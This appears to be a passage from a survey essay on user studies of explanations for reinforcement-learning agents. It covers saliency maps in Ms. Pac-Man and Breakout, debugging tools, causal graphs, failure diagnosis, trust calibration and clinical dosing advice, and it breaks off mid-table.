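The choice of scenes in a video of an agent may teach people more than a heat map laid over them. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) varied both to separate their effects. They recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned them to four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw scenes chosen at random from a recording of the agent, and two saw scenes chosen for their importance. In each pair, one group saw the plain video and the other saw it with a green heat map.

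They selected the important scenes with a method called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which measures the importance of a state as

importance = highest Q-value − second-highest Q-value

A state's importance is the gap in value between the best action and the next best. If the best action is worth 50, a next best worth 48 gives an importance of 2, meaning the choice hardly matters, while a next best worth 10 gives an importance of 40. The method picks the states with the largest gaps and skips any that look too similar to one already picked. Each video contained five such states with ten states before and after each, or about 14 seconds of play in total.

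The three agents all played Ms. Pac-Man but had learned from different rewards. One received the normal game score, one received points only for power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Participants described each agent's strategy and picked, from a list of six objects, up to three that mattered most to it. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. Huber and colleagues treat this choice as a test of appropriate trust, because the right answer is the agent that scores more.

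The object scores in the table are totals over the three agents, with points deducted for wrong objects. The effect size is a rank-biserial correlation, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the extra help does better than a randomly chosen person without it, minus the probability that they do worse. The table gives the effect size where Huber and colleagues report it.

| What one group had that the other lacked | Task | Without it | With it | Effect size | p |
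|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important scenes (neither group had maps) | Picking objects | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| Important scenes (both groups had maps) | Picking objects | 0.73 | 2.55 | 0.58 | 0.00003 |
| Important scenes (neither group had maps) | Choosing the better agent | 54% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Important scenes (both groups had maps) | Choosing the better agent | 65% | 71% | 0.13 | 0.18 |
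| Maps (random scenes) | Picking objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | – | 0.965 |
| Maps (important scenes) | Picking objects | 2.50 | 2.55 | – | 0.514 |
| Maps (random scenes) | Choosing the better agent | 54% | 65% | 0.21 | 0.062 |
| Maps (important scenes) | Choosing the better agent | 70% | 71% | – | 0.307 |
| Maps (important scenes) | Describing the strategy | 1.50 | 2.13 | 0.20 | 0.088 |

Showing people important scenes instead of random ones made a clear difference in three of four comparisons, but adding saliency maps made no significant difference in any of the five comparisons that tested them. People who saw important scenes were as good at choosing the better agent without maps as with them. Maps may have helped people who saw random scenes, but that result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

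When picking objects from random scenes, people with saliency maps scored half as much as people without them. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps helped (p = 0.965). A test of whether maps hurt would have given a p-value of about 0.035, and a two-sided test about 0.07. This hints that maps can do harm when the scenes are uninformative, but Huber and colleagues had not planned to test for harm, and the result may be due to chance.

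The encouraging result for the maps was that they improved people's written descriptions, mainly because more people wrote that the agent attends to the area around Pac-Man. The answer key listed Pac-Man's position as every agent's source of information, and the green patches drew attention to the same area. This suggests that people could read the maps, but it is less clear that the maps helped them understand how the agents' strategies differed. The important scenes were more useful for recognising an agent's particular goal, such as eating power pills.

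Most participants hardly used the maps. Those who saw green highlighting mentioned it in fewer than a third of their justifications for answers about an agent's strategy, and in even fewer when they compared agents. Some complained that the green was hard to see or took time to learn to use. In pilot studies, some agents' highlighting was spread over many areas because they had not yet learned what was important. Some people thought these agents were good because they seemed to consider more information.

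Experts may avoid this mistake. Among the nineteen participants who had taken a course in AI or done research on it, those who saw maps chose the better agent more often than those who did not. Each group had only four or five experts, which is too few to support a conclusion, but the result justifies a larger study.

Huber and colleagues' own checks showed that the maps looked nearly the same whichever action they were supposed to explain, so viewers could not have learned from them why the agent went left instead of right. The researchers also point out that a moving map gives people a lot to take in at once, although participants could pause the video and the software blended each map into the next to reduce flicker. The software also scaled each state's map separately, so viewers could not compare brightness between moments.

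Heat maps had done somewhat better in earlier experiments on image classifiers. Huber and colleagues cite two in which people with maps predicted the classifier's answer better than people without, though those with maps were still right only about 60 percent of the time. People can interpret a classifier's map by recognising the highlighted object, but with an agent they also have to work out how that object affects a plan that unfolds over many steps.

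### How the designs differ

The three experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they gave people different help and tested it at different moments.

| | Iyer and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues | Huber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 124 | 133 |
| Form of the heat map | Three still maps after a clip | Still maps for each of 14 decisions | Maps laid over a video |
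| Time with the agent | One clip per question | Up to 8 minutes per decision (12 for the first) | About 14 seconds of play per video, with pauses allowed |
| What the comparison group saw | The same clip and three screenshots | The game map, the attack and the score | The same video without maps |
| When people saw the explanation | Before predicting that same move | After each prediction | Before and while answering |

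In all three experiments, the comparison group could already watch the agent's behaviour. This is the right baseline for a display that people would use alongside a recording, but it is hard to improve on because many of the agents' moves were easy to guess from the game alone. If the comparison group had been given no information at all, the heat maps would probably have seemed more helpful.

A prediction score measures different things depending on when people see the explanation. Iyer and colleagues tested whether a map helps people predict the decision it explains. Anderson and colleagues tested whether people can apply what they learn from one decision to the next, which is harder but closer to what users of a real system need. The second design also prevents the explanation from giving away the answer. A study of the driving chart could adapt this design by letting people study a coloured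 chart for one stretch of road and then asking them to predict the car's actions on a different stretch.

Anderson and colleagues and Huber and colleagues both asked people to describe an agent's strategy, and the measured benefit of heat maps was about the same size in both studies. Assuming normally distributed scores, the difference between people with and without maps in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game converts to a rank-biserial correlation of about 0.17, close to the 0.20 that Huber and colleagues found for Ms. Pac-Man. Similar results from such different studies make a small real benefit more plausible than either result does alone, but neither was statistically significant, and Huber and colleagues found no such benefit when people picked objects from a list. The similarity also gives no sign that still maps studied for several minutes work much better than a short video. That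 would be mildly discouraging for charts, which are also still and can be studied for longer, but the games, maps and scoring differed too much for a firm conclusion.

The most practical lesson for charts is that the choice of scene matters. People might learn little about a driving agent from a chart of an uneventful stretch of road, however well they read it, just as they learned little about Ms. Pac-Man from random scenes. An experimenter who shows one group a chart of an interesting episode and another group a video of a dull one could easily mistake the effect of the episode for an effect of the chart.

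### Preferring an explanation

People's opinions of explanations can look like stronger evidence than they are. In *Temporal Explanations of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Towers and colleagues found that users preferred explanations of the agent's future to existing explanations without a time element 80.7 percent of the time. If users had no preference between the two, the figure would be about 50 percent.

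But a preference can't be scored as right or wrong. Someone may choose an explanation because it has more detail or tells a better story, and still be unable to predict what the agent will do. The viewers who admired agents with widely spread highlighting clearly preferred the agents that had learned less. In the strategy game, too, the people with the most complete explanation made the worst predictions at three decisions.

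Preferences can, however, match understanding in some tasks. In the study by Huber and colleagues, people who saw important scenes understood the agents' strategies better and were more satisfied with the videos, rating them 3.63 out of 5 against 3.17 for random scenes. When the same participants had to choose between agents, videos of important scenes again improved their answers, but the difference in satisfaction was no longer significant.

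The 80.7 percent figure also concerns forecasts, which users may have liked because they were about the future. A feature-by-time chart would not have that appeal. To learn whether the preferred explanations also work better, an experimenter has to ask the same users questions with right and wrong answers, as Towers and colleagues later did with goal identification.

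## Finding faulty agents

Saliency maps did little to help people predict an agent's next move, but they have helped more when people compare a sound agent with a faulty one. Greydanus and colleagues showed students two agents playing Breakout. The share who could tell which agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5 to 58.1 percent after they saw saliency maps.

### An agent that reads hints

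To build an agent with a known fault, Greydanus and colleagues added *hint pixels* to the top of each frame. One of these pixels lit up to show the action that a strong "expert" agent would most likely take. A new agent then learned from these frames by copying the expert rather than by trial and error. It could copy the expert by using the hints and ignoring the game. The researchers call this agent *overfit* because it succeeds by exploiting a quirk of its training environment. A control agent learned in the same way, but its hint pixels had random values, so it had to rely on the game itself. Both agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

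The 31 participants, all students at Oregon State University, watched a plain video of each agent and answered multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

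The number of people who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Participants also said what visual information they thought each agent mainly used. After the plain video, 67.7 percent said the overfit agent used the ball, and after the video with saliency, the same share said it used the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball because the saliency map highlighted both the ball and the pixels in some frames.

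Most viewers could tell from the map where the agent got its information, but judging the agent was harder. Twenty-one people identified the hints and only 18 chose the control agent, so at least three noticed what the overfit agent was doing but did not rate the control agent as more robust.

The study's design makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the maps alone. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so seeing the videos a second time may have helped. Asking the same question again after adding a conspicuous overlay also suggests to participants that their answer should change. These problems can hardly explain why so many people named the hint pixels, but they may explain part of the shift in the table.

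The sample is also small. A 95 percent confidence interval for the 58.1 percent runs from roughly 40 to 75 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected if people picked between the two agents at random. Whether the change between the two rounds is statistically significant depends on how many people switched in each direction, but the paper reports only totals. The p-value is about 0.016 if seven people switched to the control agent and nobody switched away, but about 0.065 if nine switched to it and two switched away.

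The fault was about as easy to reveal with a heat map as a fault can be, because the hints stayed for the whole video in a part of the screen where a Breakout player has no reason to look. Participants could also compare the faulty agent with a sound one, whereas a developer usually has only one agent and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

Greydanus and colleagues also used their maps on agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and the racing game Enduro that never reached human level. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the corridors of the maze but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they noticed that the agent lost no reward when a ghost caught it. In Enduro, the agent seemed to respond to distant mountains rather than to a car in front of it. Both diagnoses are plausible, and the first led to something a developer could fix. But the researchers did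 not change the reward and retrain the agent to see if it would start to avoid ghosts. Atrey and colleagues found with Breakout and Amidar that an obvious interpretation of a map can fail when someone tests it.

### Experts with several views of one agent

Developers rarely use a saliency map on its own. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) built *DRLViz*, a tool that combines one with several other views, and tried it on an agent that moves through a maze in the video game Doom. The agent has to collect four items in a fixed order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and a soul-sphere (a blue ball). Picking up an item too early kills it. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so it keeps a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at every time step.

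The largest view in DRLViz is a heat map of this memory, with a row for each number and a column for each time step. The colours show the value of each number, not how much it contributed to an action, though the heat map looks like a feature-by-time chart. Other views show the probability of each action over time, the agent's path on a map, and a plot that places similar memory states close together. Users can also replay what the agent saw, with or without a saliency map.

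Three experts in reinforcement learning each watched a ten-minute demonstration and then explored recorded episodes for 35 minutes while thinking aloud.

| Expert | What the expert concluded | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two memory elements record that the agent has picked up the health pack | Memory heat map |
| 1 | The agent returned to a dead end it had already visited, so its memory had not stored the dead end | Action probabilities, path and replay |
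| 2 | One memory element records that the agent has seen the health pack | Memory heat map |
| 2 | The agent ignored the soul-sphere until it had the other three items | Saliency map and replay, supported by the memory heat map |
| 3 | The agent's memory states form groups that match its current objective, such as finding the green armour | Plot of similar memory states |
| 3 | One memory element records that the agent has seen armour | Memory heat map |

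Only the conclusion about the soul-sphere came from saliency. Expert 1 found the dead end, the closest thing to a fault in the list, from the agent's actions and path, which any recording would show. All three experts rated the plot of similar memory states the most useful view.

The soul-sphere also shows how much interpretation a saliency map needs. The map highlighted nothing on the sphere when the agent first came across it. Expert 2 first thought the agent had not perceived the sphere, but later concluded that the agent was ignoring it on purpose. The map fits both explanations. The difference matters to a developer because an agent that fails to perceive the sphere might walk into it too early and die. One could test this by placing the sphere directly in the agent's path at the start of an episode.

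Jaunet and colleagues describe the experts' conclusions as hypotheses to study outside the tool. This caution is wise, because Expert 3 first thought that the memory element he was examining recorded the green armour in particular, then looked at other episodes and found that it also responded to the red armour. The study can't show how reliably the tool exposes faults, because nobody had planted a fault and there were no right answers to score the experts against. Expert 1 also had an unusual advantage, having designed the agent and its task and been the main collaborator on the tool's design.

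### A gearbox that engineers can read

Engineers in industry may prefer to replace the network with something they can check line by line. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, a project with Bosch Engineering, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to choose gears for a simulated car from its speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. The car industry's software safety standard doesn't account for machine learning, so they copied the agent's choices into a small decision tree and turned the tree into a look-up table with 30 cells, each giving the gear for one combination of input ranges.

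One cell in the table looks wrong. Above about 40 km/h, with the pedal at most halfway down, the table selects eighth gear at engine speeds up to 3,667 revolutions per minute and fifth gear above that. In a simulated test drive, the car dropped to fifth when the original network stayed in eighth. Laflamme and colleagues suggest that an engineer could change the cell to eighth and check whether the car does better. The fault is in the simplified copy, not the agent, so a saliency display of the original network could not have revealed it.

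The paper also contains SHAP plots, with no time axis, that show how the three inputs affect the probability that the tree selects each gear. They show that high speeds favour high gears, as any driver would expect, but Laflamme and colleagues credit the look-up table with exposing the odd cell. A plain graph of the selected gear over time revealed another weakness, as both the network and the tree changed gear much more often than a conventional controller. The reward covered fuel use and how well the car kept to a target speed, but not comfort or wear.

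Laflamme and colleagues measured the car's performance. On the main test drive, the table's decision tree achieved 40.9 miles per gallon, compared with 38.8 for the conventional controller and 46.5 for the full network. They did not test how many engineers new to the project could find the odd cell using the table or the SHAP plots. Engineers could plausibly catch such errors in a table with 30 cells, but the evidence for this is the research team's own inspection.

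### Causal graphs for a strategy game

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) tested experts in *CausalXRL*, but with causal graphs rather than saliency displays. The agent they studied plays MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two sides gather resources and build units. Each node in the graph is the number of units of one kind, and an arrow means that a change in one number leads to a change in another. For example, more barracks lead to more long-range units, which lead to fewer heavy enemy units. The arrows come from statistical models of recorded games, and the researchers say the arrows do not represent the agent's internal reasoning.

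Eight experienced players of strategy games looked at game states and chose from a list what would happen next. Each player answered different questions with and without a graph of the current situation. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graph and four out of eight without it. According to the paper's main text, players could step back through earlier states and inspect each feature's SHAP value when they had no graph, but the appendix mentions only the earlier states. If they did have SHAP values, this is one of the few comparisons of feature scores with another kind of explanation, and players predicted better with the other kind.

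The numbers are too small to settle whether the graph helps. If each player gave one answer in each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse, and a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. At least one question also favoured the graph. Players had to say which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the arrows from the enemy's heavy units come close to giving the answer.

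Besides the graphs for single situations, the players saw a graph that summarised all the recorded games, with arrows but no strengths. One participant thought it made sense to leave out the strengths because "aggregated effects can be misleading" when the relationship between two features varies. This was an opinion, not a result of the study, but a similar problem affected the whole-task SHAP averages by Engelhardt and colleagues, which hid features that mattered only when a robot was about to fall. An average could also hide a fault that appears only in rare situations, which is a reason to prefer displays that keep the time axis.

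The same participant was puzzled by two arrows suggesting that heavy and long-range units on the agent's side each reduced the number of the other, but accepted this as a trade-off in what to build after the experimenter explained it. In the summary graph, however, both arrows disappeared when Zhang and colleagues raised their statistical threshold from 95 to 99 percent. People can come to find an arrow reasonable even when the evidence for it is fairly weak, and this is probably just as true of a bright patch on a heat map.

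### Naming the cause of a failure

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested more directly whether an explanation helps people find out what went wrong. Their agent made coffee in a simple video game, using recipes with odd ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. It had trained in a kitchen that never changed. The experimenters then changed it in four ways, and each time the agent failed or wasted effort.

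The explanations were generated pictures, not saliency maps. A *world model* is a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change after an action. Singh and colleagues added a second network that takes a state and the action that led to it, and predicts the state before. To explain a mistake, they start with the action the agent should have taken and use the world model to predict its result. They then use the second network to work back from that result to a picture of the kitchen in which the agent would have taken that action.

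Seventy people recruited online watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. With each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a generated picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then stated the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases for what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the experimenters did | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
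|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked access to a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The explanations helped in every case, and people who had them took no longer to answer. This is much stronger evidence than the Breakout survey, because Singh and colleagues assigned participants to the two groups at random, used four different failures and scored answers they knew to be right or wrong.

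The first row is the most relevant to hidden faults. The agent in it depended on an object irrelevant to the recipe, much as the Breakout agent depended on its hints. Only one of the 33 people without explanations found the cause, which is worse than guessing. Presumably, people suspect the objects that a recipe needs. Even with the pictures, only 10 of 37 people found it.

A heat map is unlikely to provide the same benefit. The generated pictures showed the kitchen the agent expected next to the kitchen it was in, so participants could spot the difference. A saliency map of the actual frame can't highlight an object that is missing from it. The experimenters also made sure that the snapshots included the moment the agent went wrong, so participants did not have to find it in the video. A step-importance bar is meant to help people find that moment. A useful follow-up would show one group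 the videos with such a bar and another group the same videos with heat maps, and ask both the same questions.

### A fault that looks like good play

Participants in the Breakout survey and the coffee study knew they were looking for a weakness. A display would be more valuable if it could alert people to a fault in an agent they had no reason to doubt.

One such fault occurs in Pong, where the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is by watching the opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made importance maps of trained Pong agents. The maps marked all three moving objects, the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of agents that aim the ball past their opponent. The agents beat this opponent easily, but when the researchers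 hid the opponent, they could no longer return the ball.

An earlier experiment points to the same weakness without using maps. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared two scripted opponents. One followed the ball all the time, as the Atari opponent does, and the other followed it only when it was moving towards them. Agents trained against the first opponent often won with the full 21 points, but against the second opponent or a person, they did no better than an agent that acts at random.

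The importance maps by Delfosse and colleagues correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered to the Pong agent, but they couldn't show whether the agent treated the paddle as an obstacle to get the ball past or as a substitute for the ball. A sound agent could therefore produce the same map as a faulty one. In Breakout with the hint pixels, the location of the bright patch revealed the fault, because a sound agent has no use for that part of the screen.

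Greydanus and colleagues suspected a similar fault in their own Pong agent, but for the opposite reason. They took the low saliency on the approaching ball and the opponent as a sign that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works against this one opponent. They did not test it against another. The two teams used different kinds of network, so their maps need not agree. But viewers would have no simple rule for spotting a faulty agent if high saliency on the opponent can suggest a fault in one agent and low saliency can suggest a fault in another.

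A feature-by-time chart might do better, because it could show the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in separate rows. With mixed states, a strongly coloured row for the paddle would show that the agent's action changes when the paddle moves without the ball. The reader would still have to realise that this is suspicious. With matching states, the chart would tend to divide the importance between the two rows, as happened with direction and distance on the road signs.

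No study appears to have measured how many people notice the fault when they see saliency displays of such an agent and have no reason to doubt it. The Pong studies tested agents rather than viewers, but they show that hiding one object or changing the opponent can expose a fault that a saliency map leaves ambiguous. A developer with a simulator can easily do either.

### The decisive step in a language model's work

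Step-importance displays have a new use in agents built on language models, which may take hundreds of steps to fix software or research a question. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a single early decision can cause such a run to fail, and that finding that decision by hand is expensive and gives inconsistent results. A bar that marks the decisive step could spare a developer from reading much of the run.

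Most research so far measures whether software can find that step. *FALAT* (2026) reports that its best configuration identified the exact step in 46.0 percent of failed runs by automatically generated teams of agents and 29.1 percent of those by human-designed teams. When it missed, it was usually off by only a few steps. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), four recent language models found the critical step between 41 and 44 percent of the time on average, even though the scoring also accepted any of the three steps before it. On a set of difficult software tasks, none exceeded 24 percent.

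A bar based on these methods would therefore often highlight the wrong step. This may be harmless if the right step is nearby, because a developer will probably still find it, but a bar that sends the developer to a different part of a long run could be worse than no bar. Only a test with users could show which happens more often, and it would have to include runs that the software had marked wrongly.

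No one seems to have run such a test of a step-importance display for language-model agents, but two user studies come close. *AgentStepper* (2026) recruited 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates to test an interactive debugger for agents that write software. The participants answered questions about what one agent had done and looked for bugs in the programs of two others. The same tasks could be used to test an importance bar. In *DiLLS* (2026), users diagnosed failures in groups of cooperating agents using summaries at several levels of detail. The researchers had no agreed list of correct diagnoses to score against, so they asked participants to cite evidence for the failures they reported.

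Experimenters could avoid that problem by planting a bug at a known step, as Greydanus and colleagues planted hints and Singh and colleagues moved objects. The bug would have to leave the steps around it looking sensible, because if the mistake is obvious from the record, the group without a bar will find it too.

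## Confidence and trust

A developer who studies a display and finds nothing wrong will probably trust the agent more, even if the agent has a fault that the display did not show. A higher trust rating is therefore not enough to show that a display is useful. Suppose people rate their trust in five sound agents and five faulty ones, and give each 3 out of 5. One display raises every rating to 4. Another raises the ratings of the sound agents to 4 and lowers those of the faulty ones to 2. The average with the second display is still 3, so an experimenter who compares only averages will prefer the first, even though only the second helps people choose an agent.

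Trust is calibrated when it follows accuracy, as it does with the second display. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, argue that nobody can verify in practice that people's trust fully matches what a system deserves. They instead test only whether people trust a better image classifier more than a worse one. Comparing people's confidence in each answer with their accuracy is more exact, but it measures their trust in their own reading of a display, which can differ from their trust in the agent. For example, someone who is rightly sure that an agent is trying to lose may rightly refuse to rely on it.

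### Naming an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested confidence this way in their goal-identification study, which used four Ms. Pac-Man agents. The first earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned a point for each energy pill or ghost. The third earned half a point for every time step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every time step it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

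The 100 participants recruited online each answered 16 questions, four with each of four kinds of explanation. Each explanation was about an agent's decision at one moment. Guessing would give the right answer 25 percent of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|
| A video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 44 |
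| A chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| A SARFA map of the features that favoured the next action | 22.5% | 5 |

The results for the SARFA maps look like guesswork. If 100 people guessed, about 5 would get at least three answers right and 68 would get at least one. With the maps, the numbers were 5 and 67.

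The most successful explanation showed the agent's behaviour without importance scores. Even so, people often confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent was trying to eat dots, people named energy pills and ghosts in 46 answers and dots in 41.

The reward chart worked mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, where 50.5 percent of answers were right, compared with an average of only about 30 percent for the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone. To separate the other goals, they had to consider how large and how frequent the rewards were. For example, the expected rewards should be a steady half point per step for an agent rewarded for surviving, but occasional whole points for one that hunts ghosts. Most participants missed this information in the chart.

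With the description of the next action, participants also did well on one goal, correctly identifying the agent that was trying to survive 46.5 percent of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers with this explanation, although it was correct for only 100. They chose it about a third of the time when the agent had another goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is playing sensibly. If so, that assumption explains part of the good result, and it could also hide a fault in a badly trained agent.

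With the SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. People most often mistook both the dot-eating and the surviving agent for the one that eats energy pills and ghosts. They mistook the pill-and-ghost eater for the survivor, and the agent that was trying to die for the dot-eater (37 of 100 answers). Towers and colleagues explain that such maps work only if the features people think matter for a given goal are the ones the network relies on. A ghost that is bright on the map, for instance, could be one the agent is fleeing, hunting or deliberately running into.

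This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for systematic confusion is weaker than it looks. If everyone guessed, there would be about a 32 percent chance that the correct goal was not the most common answer for any of the four agents. The 37 answers are more striking, but guessing would still produce a count that high for at least one of the twelve wrong pairings of agent and goal roughly 6 percent of the time. It is safer to conclude that people learned nothing about the goal from the maps than that the maps consistently misled them.

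### Confidence against accuracy

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table merges the two lowest levels into one group and the two highest into another, and shows the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Accuracy when unconfident | Accuracy when neutral | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar behaviour | 37.8% (37) | 48.9% (92) | 56.8% (271) |
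| Expected rewards | 35.2% (88) | 32.6% (132) | 36.7% (180) |
| Next action | 33.3% (51) | 28.7% (129) | 27.7% (220) |
| SARFA map | 17.5% (97) | 25.2% (115) | 23.9% (188) |

When participants used the SARFA maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 23.9 percent of those were right. A developer who acted only on the confident answers would do no better than one who picked goals at random. The unconfident answers were less accurate, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

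Confidence rose clearly with accuracy only when people saw the video. Even then, 117 of their 271 confident answers were wrong, so an explanation can improve people's answers and still leave them overconfident.

People's overall ratings also poorly reflected how accurate they were with each explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the video 3.56 and the description of the next action 3.50 for how well each helped them understand the agent's goal, but they were right almost twice as often with the video. Of the four explanations, the reward chart came second in accuracy but last in confidence, ease and understanding.

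This last result also complicates the finding that users prefer explanations of an agent's future. The video comes from the 2024 paper by Towers and colleagues that reported this preference, and here it again did best on both ratings and accuracy. The reward chart also describes the future, but people disliked it. Towers and colleagues note that it is the most technical of the four explanations and requires a basic understanding of rewards.

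The short test may explain some of the weak relation between ratings and accuracy. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, and someone who guesses has a 26 percent chance of getting at least two right. Scores this noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. Towers and colleagues would consider asking more questions, explaining the displays better, and adding attention checks if they repeated the study. They also note that the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which may have made some goals harder to recognise.

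The study had no group that answered without an explanation, so it can't show whether the maps were useless or slightly harmful compared with the game picture alone. Each map was also a single image explaining one action, and a replayed saliency map might have given people more information. The reward chart did have a time axis, but it showed expected rewards, not feature importance. None of the four results therefore applies directly to a feature-by-time chart, where a viewer could see whether a nearby ghost made the agent move away throughout an episode, which no single map can show.

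The driving agent would suit a direct test. Its reward includes four penalties, so an experimenter could train four cars, each with a different penalty dominant, then ask participants to match a chart to each car's goal and rate their confidence. A comparison group would see the charts without colours.

### A single rating at the end

Many studies give people one questionnaire about one agent, which measures only how much they trust it. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, did this with 120 people and an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Their explanations were short texts with a diagram of causes and effects. If a participant asked why the agent had built supply depots instead of barracks, the answer was that it needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

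Participants watched five clips and asked questions about them, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. The maximum score was 16, and always answering "I don't know" would score 8. People given causal explanations averaged 10.90, compared with 8.53 for people given none (p = 0.006). In the condition closest to a display of feature importance, the explanations only named a relevant variable that an action was likely to increase. People in that condition averaged 8.97, hardly more than those without explanations.

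At the end, participants rated whether the agent was predictable, reliable and safe, and how confident they were in it. The groups did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues had expected a better understanding of the agent to promote trust. They suggest that this may require more interaction, or that their agent may be "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

Madumal and colleagues' trust ratings cannot show whether trust was calibrated, because the study did not compare a stronger agent with a weaker one. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to their accuracy. People given causal explanations predicted more accurately than people who saw only relevant variables, but they did not rate their understanding significantly higher.

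*ReShap* describes a "trust calibration" task in its methods section. Participants watch paired clips of Ms. Pac-Man, one played by the original network and one by a simpler copy, such as a decision tree, and rate how much they trust each player. Two ratings would be better than one, but they measure calibration only if one player deserves more trust than the other. In Ms. Pac-Man, the decision tree scored almost exactly as well as two of the three networks it copied. The third network took the same action throughout, so its copy played identically.

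The experiment the paper then reports has only the single rating of the decision tree after four trials, with no paired clips. Those trials gave participants little basis for trust. They had to follow numbers such as "Feature 2 = 6187.522" through the tree, and the features had no recognisable meaning. Participants could trace every path correctly without learning whether the resulting moves were good.

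### Deciding when to take over

People's decisions about when to take control from an agent can reveal calibration better than a rating. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked people to make such decisions after seeing how an agent acts at moments when its choice matters most. Their measure resembles the one that Huber and colleagues used to select scenes, but it compares the best action with the average of all actions instead of the next best:

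criticality = highest Q-value − average Q-value over all actions

A step-importance bar could display this number for every time step, but Huang and colleagues used it to choose scenes. They trained the agents with a method that encourages random behaviour when the choice makes little difference, because ordinary training can produce an agent that acts as if every moment were critical.

In the main study, 60 people judged two agents that steered a car along a simulated highway. The agent with more training crashed about once in 700 time steps and the other about once in 640. The less-trained agent also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. One group of participants saw ten critical moments for each agent, another saw ten random moments, and a third watched a minute of driving. All participants then rated both agents and said how likely they would be to take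 control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

People who saw the critical moments were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the difference was not significant in the other two groups. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. An experimenter who collected only the ratings could have concluded that the critical moments made no difference.

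This is some of the best evidence that showing important moments can improve calibration, though it doesn't show that people took over at the right times. The test combined all seven critical situations, so people may have been warier of the worse agent everywhere, even where it drove well. People shown the critical moments were also less inclined than the other groups to take control of either agent, so the moments raised trust in the worse agent as well as helping people tell the two apart. Since the agents' crash rates were so similar, it is unclear how large a difference in trust would have been appropriate.

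In an earlier study, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people constructed sets of critical moments from Pong, some with a deliberate error. Trust dropped sharply when the agent made a wrong move, but not when a critical moment was missing from the set or an unimportant one was included. Unless it also shows the action, a step-importance bar exposes only the latter errors, which are wrong judgements about when the choice matters. Almost half of the people whose set contained no errors would still have taken control in a critical situation similar to one they had seen the agent handle correctly.

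### Doctors and dosing advice

Clinical studies test how much experts rely on AI advice about the kind of decisions they make at work. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors advice from a reinforcement-learning system called the AI Clinician. The system suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

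Each doctor prescribed both treatments for a series of written cases. In some they saw only the patient's data, and in others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, the system's suggestion, or the suggestion with a list of the five most important features. Because different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, the researchers could measure how far each kind of information shifted the dose:

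| Information | Shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| System's suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
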